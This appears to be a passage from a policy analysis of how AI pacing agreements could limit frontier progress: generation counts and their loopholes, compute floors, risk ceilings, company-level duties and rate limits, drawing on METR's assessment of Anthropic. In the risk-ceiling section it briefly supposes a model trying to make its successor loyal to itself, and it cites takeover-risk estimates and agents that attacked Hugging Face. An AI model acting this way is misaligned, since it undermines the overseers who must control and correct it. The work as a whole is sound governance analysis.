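Even an evaluator with full access would have to deal with companies that follow the clause's wording but defeat its purpose. For example, a pretraining run that uses 80 percent as much compute as the largest earlier run begins a generation, but a company could avoid this by splitting it into four runs of 20 percent each, even if each continues from the weights of the one before. To prevent this, the clause could add together the compute of all runs that share weights or learn from one another's outputs, and date the generation from the run that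 takes the total past the threshold. This would require records of where all the training data came from. It would also discourage laboratories from reusing the results of small experiments, since reuse could make an experiment count as part of a large run.

A laboratory can evade the definition more easily by describing pretraining as post-training, so the pretraining trigger should cover any run above the size limit, whatever the laboratory calls it. The drawback is that a very long run of safety training would then also begin a new generation.

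Companies could also disguise training work as service to customers. The AI Futures Project warns that an outside firm could use a laboratory's model to generate training data or reinforcement-learning attempts, then send back the graded results. It proposes that laboratories agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. It thinks whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify compliance if the penalties were harsh enough. The ban has a drawback, because laboratories also use conversations with customers to learn where their products fail.

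Stockpiling is harder to prevent. A finished model is the easier kind of stockpile to handle, because the clause counts it once tests show the rise, even if nobody is using it yet. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and the clause would apply to that model like any other. To test large models, the auditor would need a complete list of them and time on the laboratory's chips.

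The AI Futures Project expects that companies under a pause could generate data for future models in advance and that their staff would keep finding efficiency improvements. A laboratory that normally gains 14 points a year could save up 18 months of such work and gain 21 points at once. It would cross four capability lines and then have to wait two years before its next generation, so its average pace would stay within the limit despite the jump. The agreement could require approval for any training run that the laboratory expects to cross more than two lines. But forecasts can be off by several points, so a regulator would block some ordinary runs and approve some that turn out to exceed that threshold.

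A laboratory could also make its gains in the harness instead of the model. Suppose that when it joins the agreement, its reference model scores 160 in the standard harness and 162 in the laboratory's own product. A year later, its newest model scores 162 in the standard harness but 171 in the product. Under the clause, this counts as a gain of 2 points, but customers and the laboratory's own researchers have a system that is 9 points better.

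A rule to counter this would require filing both scores at the start and comparing the whole product with its earlier version at regular intervals. A 5-point rise should lead to a full assessment but not a wait, since outside programmers may have written much of the software. Companies would have to pay for two sets of tests, and their product scores would not be comparable because each company would use a different harness.

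## Limits that do not count generations

The combined clause needs an agreed index, a shared auditor and a growing list of rules against evasion, all to establish when a new generation has begun. That effort makes sense only if a pacing agreement has to count generations.

### The argument for counting

Proposals seldom spell out the case for a count, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A pacing agreement exists to limit how fast capability advances.
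2. Capability advances in steps.
3. Somebody can identify each step when it happens.
4. Fewer steps a year means less risk.
5. Therefore, a pacing agreement needs to limit the number of steps, which means counting generations.

Limiting progress is only a means to safety, so a company could ask why it should slow down if its safeguards are keeping up. Amodei's fifth principle partly allows for this. As Mynavi News describes it, the authorities could block training or deployment only when a model fails the safety standards for its level of capability. But safeguards take time to develop. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that even if AIs do most of the safety research, developers need enough time at each stage to make sure that the AIs they build in the next one are safe. This is a good reason to limit progress while nobody can measure the risk itself with much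 confidence.

The claim that capability advances in steps is more doubtful. After o1, no record on Epoch's index beat the previous one by more than about 4.5 points, so any generations a rule finds in that series are mostly products of the rule. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that the public models could suggest steady progress with a sudden jump at Mythos, but thinks this reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. However, the argument doesn't depend on natural steps, because a rule can divide continuous progress into steps.

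The steps are difficult to identify because scores are uncertain, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure. Fixed boundaries limit the effect of measurement errors. If scores rise 14 points a year, a score that is 2 points too high brings one boundary forward by about 52 days but does not move the next. Fixed boundaries no longer help if the tests become so easy that every new score is unreliable.

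The weakest premise is that fewer steps mean less risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI already had, so a longer wait before the next generation would not have stopped them. Risk also depends on how many copies are running, what they have access to and how well the company guards the weights. Spacing out the steps does give people more time to find faults in each model, if the agreement also caps the size of each step and the laboratories use the time. Carlsmith warns of "overhangs", progress that builds up during a period of restraint and harms a society that has not adapted to it.

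Even if all four premises are true, it follows only that counting generations would help. An agreement *needs* a count only if every other kind of limit works less well.

Some lawmakers would limit how powerful AI can become instead of how fast it advances. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. This ban needs only one threshold, but it allows progress below that threshold at any speed.

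### Compute floors

A compute floor is a minimum share of computing power that a company has to devote to a particular use. The AI Futures Project suggests, for example, 70 percent for serving outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research or donations to safety non-profits. That leaves 5 percent for capability research, including training, experiments and running the AIs that do the research.

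Floors remove the need to decide what counts as a new model. An auditor checks what each chip is doing, whether the model on it is a new flagship or last year's.

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect with its model of how AI progress might accelerate, with the floors taking effect once AI has fully automated software engineering. The group assumes that safety research also advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which brings the effective share for capability research to 10 percent. Progress slows, but most of the extra time comes while AIs are still relatively weak. The group would prefer that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and more capable AIs could help with safety research. Under the nine-month age rule, most of the extra time does come later, when AIs are more capable.

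A fixed percentage may not restrain a company for long, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a company used 60 percent of its compute for capability research before the rule, and the rule reduces that to an effective share of 10 percent, a sixfold cut. If the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, progress falls to about 41 percent of its old pace, from 14 index points a year to just under 6. But if the company's total compute triples every year, after about 20 months it will be using as much compute for capability research as it did before the rule.

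The averaging period also matters. If the 5 percent is a yearly average, a company could use all its chips for capability research for 18 days and none for the rest of the year. If an auditor checked the average every month, the company could do this for only a day and a half each month.

Auditors have to distinguish outside use from inside use instead of identifying new models. The AI Futures Project's ban on buying AI-generated data deals with the most obvious abuse. It is harder to classify a contractor who pays for the model like any other customer, then uses it to write the laboratory's training software. Researchers at rival AI companies are also genuine customers, so one laboratory's 70 percent could speed up capability research at another.

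Auditors would also have to separate safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project would check whether the company has published the work instead, and would introduce this requirement gradually:

1. Start with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if all of it went to capabilities.
2. Require the company to publish all results and code from that compute, apart from pre-approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
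3. Let researchers ask auditors for further redactions, while the auditors, who can see everything, make sure that the company publishes any capability gains.
4. Raise the floor to around 25 percent once the arrangement produces safety progress without too much capability progress.

A company might keep its production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it through publication, and the experiments would then be less informative about its real models. Carlsmith sees a similar difficulty in restraint generally, because the rules have to allow the alignment research that they are supposed to make time for. The estimate of pace also depends on how much safety research advances capabilities. If half of the safety compute did so, instead of the fifth that the AI Futures Project assumes, the effective share for capability research would be 17.5 percent.

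### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project would ideally have regulators limit risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the existential risk from a company's operations over a coming period. Regulators would take a weighted average of these estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require it to stay below a ceiling such as 1 percent a month.

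That figure comes from a worked example. At full speed, developers take 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation reduces the risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. There are three frontier companies. If each independently runs a risk p every month for m months, the total risk is

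1 − (1 − p)^(3m)

Over 18 months, a total of 40 percent corresponds to a monthly risk of 0.94 percent for each company, or roughly 1 percent.

However, the rule is meant to make this period longer. If it lasted 30 months and each company stayed at 1 percent a month, the total risk would be about 60 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, each company would have to average 0.57 percent a month. A monthly ceiling therefore needs a limit on total risk as well, or it has to fall as the period gets longer. The AI Futures Project expects early months to be safer than later ones, so it would set the maximum for any one month above the average.

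The group admits that even 1 percent is enormously high. It compares the figure with the FAA's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread over the hours in a month, 1 percent is about 14,000 times that limit, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash.

A risk ceiling doesn't require a definition of a new model, and it can cover changes that a generation count misses. A better harness, more copies or careless permissions can raise the estimated risk while the weights stay the same. The ceiling also gives companies a reason to take precautions other than slowing down. A company that catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself can reduce its risk by withdrawing the model, and a design that is safer but ten times less efficient may become worth using.

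However, the limit depends on judgement, and competent assessors can differ. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because its staff survey had problems with sample size and framing. Agreeing on a percentage, which neither dispute required, would be even harder.

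Whether a company breaks the rule can also depend on how the estimates are combined. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 3 percent. The average is 1.2 percent, which breaks the rule, but the median is 0.5 percent, which is well within it. One very worried assessor can stop a company if the rule uses the average, whereas the median in this example would stay at 0.5 percent even if the highest estimate were 30 percent.

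Companies would have a strong reason to pressure the assessors, and a government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project thinks compute floors are harder to abuse this way because violations are easier to prove. Carlsmith would still make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certified that the company met clear safety standards. He wants companies to justify their plans in at least as much detail as nuclear power and commercial aviation do now. Clear standards, which someone would first have to write, would leave the certifier less discretion than a single percentage would.

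### Duties attached to the company

A law that applies to the whole company also avoids having to define a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan developed their entity-based approach partly in response to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models above 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Critics objected that as compute became cheaper, the threshold would eventually cover models far behind the frontier. A later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

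Their spending threshold would bring all of a company's activities under the law, including those unrelated to any particular model, such as protecting secret algorithms or watching for sabotage by insiders. They point out that financial and insurance regulation often works this way because risky products in those industries change quickly. They count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so a regulator could know each one well.

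A company gains nothing by calling its new model an update if the same duties apply either way. But an entity-based law determines only who has to follow the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the duties open, so such a law would still need something like a compute floor or a risk ceiling to limit pace.

A law based on company spending also has to define the company. Suppose the law applies above $1 billion of yearly research spending. Two affiliates that spend $600 million each would be exempt unless the law added their budgets together. A small firm that cheaply distilled a rival's flagship model could stay below the threshold while offering much the same capabilities. Still, regulators have more experience tracing ownership and spending than comparing neural networks.

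### Limiting the rate of progress

The most direct alternative is to limit the rate at which a company's models improve. Let S(t) be the highest score that any of its models has reached by date t, w the length of the measuring period and R the permitted rate. The company complies if

[S(t) − S(t − w)] / w ≤ R

Every model counts towards the score, so nobody has to decide which of them are new.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure such a rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave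 it free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR estimated that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its overall judgement that the rate has doubled also draws on the interviews and internal data, and applies only to well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

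Suppose that an agreement limited each company to 1.5 times its earlier rate. Whether Anthropic had complied would depend on how the assessor did the calculation:

| Basis for the estimate | Increase in rate | Within a limit of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's published estimate, with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× | No |
| METR's main estimate, with newer unreleased models | 1.9× | No |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4× | Yes |
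| METR's range across alternative analyses | 1.1× to 2.9× | Depends on the analysis |

METR got a lower figure when it included all developers. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

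A limit of exactly two would have been no easier to apply. Anthropic already treats a doubling of the rate of progress as one condition for its threshold on automated AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded that level. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A fixed limit would make a company's permission to continue depend on a difference of 0.03, which is far too small to justify the decision.

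The terms of the assessment limited what METR could publish. METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted heavily. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and which findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Thezvi's excerpts from the assessment show that, in a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to give even to METR.

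Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but if an assessor ruled that one laboratory had exceeded a rate limit, its rivals would have to trust a calculation they couldn't repeat. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement even within METR's team.

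The length of the measuring period is also a compromise. If each score could be wrong by 2 points in either direction, the difference between two scores could be wrong by about 2.8, assuming independent errors. Measured over a year, a recent rate of 14 points a year would be uncertain by 2.8 points a year. Measured over three months, it would be uncertain by about 11 points a year, almost as much as the rate itself. A short period therefore produces many false alarms, while a long one may reveal excessive speed only after the company has built the models.

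A relative limit such as "twice as fast as before" also requires more of an index than a capability boundary does. Lewis argues that a point on an index has no constant meaning. If so, nobody can tell whether progress is twice as fast.

### Where generations come back

Rate limits are closely related to generation counts. If R is 10 points a year and the measuring period is six months, a company can gain at most 5 points in any six months. This allows about the same long-run pace as a 5-point generation step with a six-month wait. A rate limit avoids classifying each model, but it provides no event that could set the date of a test or start a waiting period.

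An assessor measuring the rate also has to choose which models to measure, because a laboratory has too many checkpoints to run a full set of tests on all of them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models in METR's data, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because it included new unreleased models. If the company chose the checkpoints, it could influence its measured speed by leaving out the best ones.

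Compute floors lead to the same choice, because the AI Futures Project would adjust them based on tests of internal models. Under a risk ceiling, assessors have to consider any training run that will finish during the assessment period. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies may need a plan for when a run produces a more capable model than expected, which someone would have to notice. Ball and Ramakrishnan also allow an entity-based law to include some requirements about particular models' properties.

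A fairly loose definition is enough for choosing what to test. An assessor could test the most capable checkpoint every month, as well as any model about to get new users, tools or permissions. If the assessor tests a model that has barely changed, the company loses some staff time and compute, but it does not have to wait six months before building the next model.
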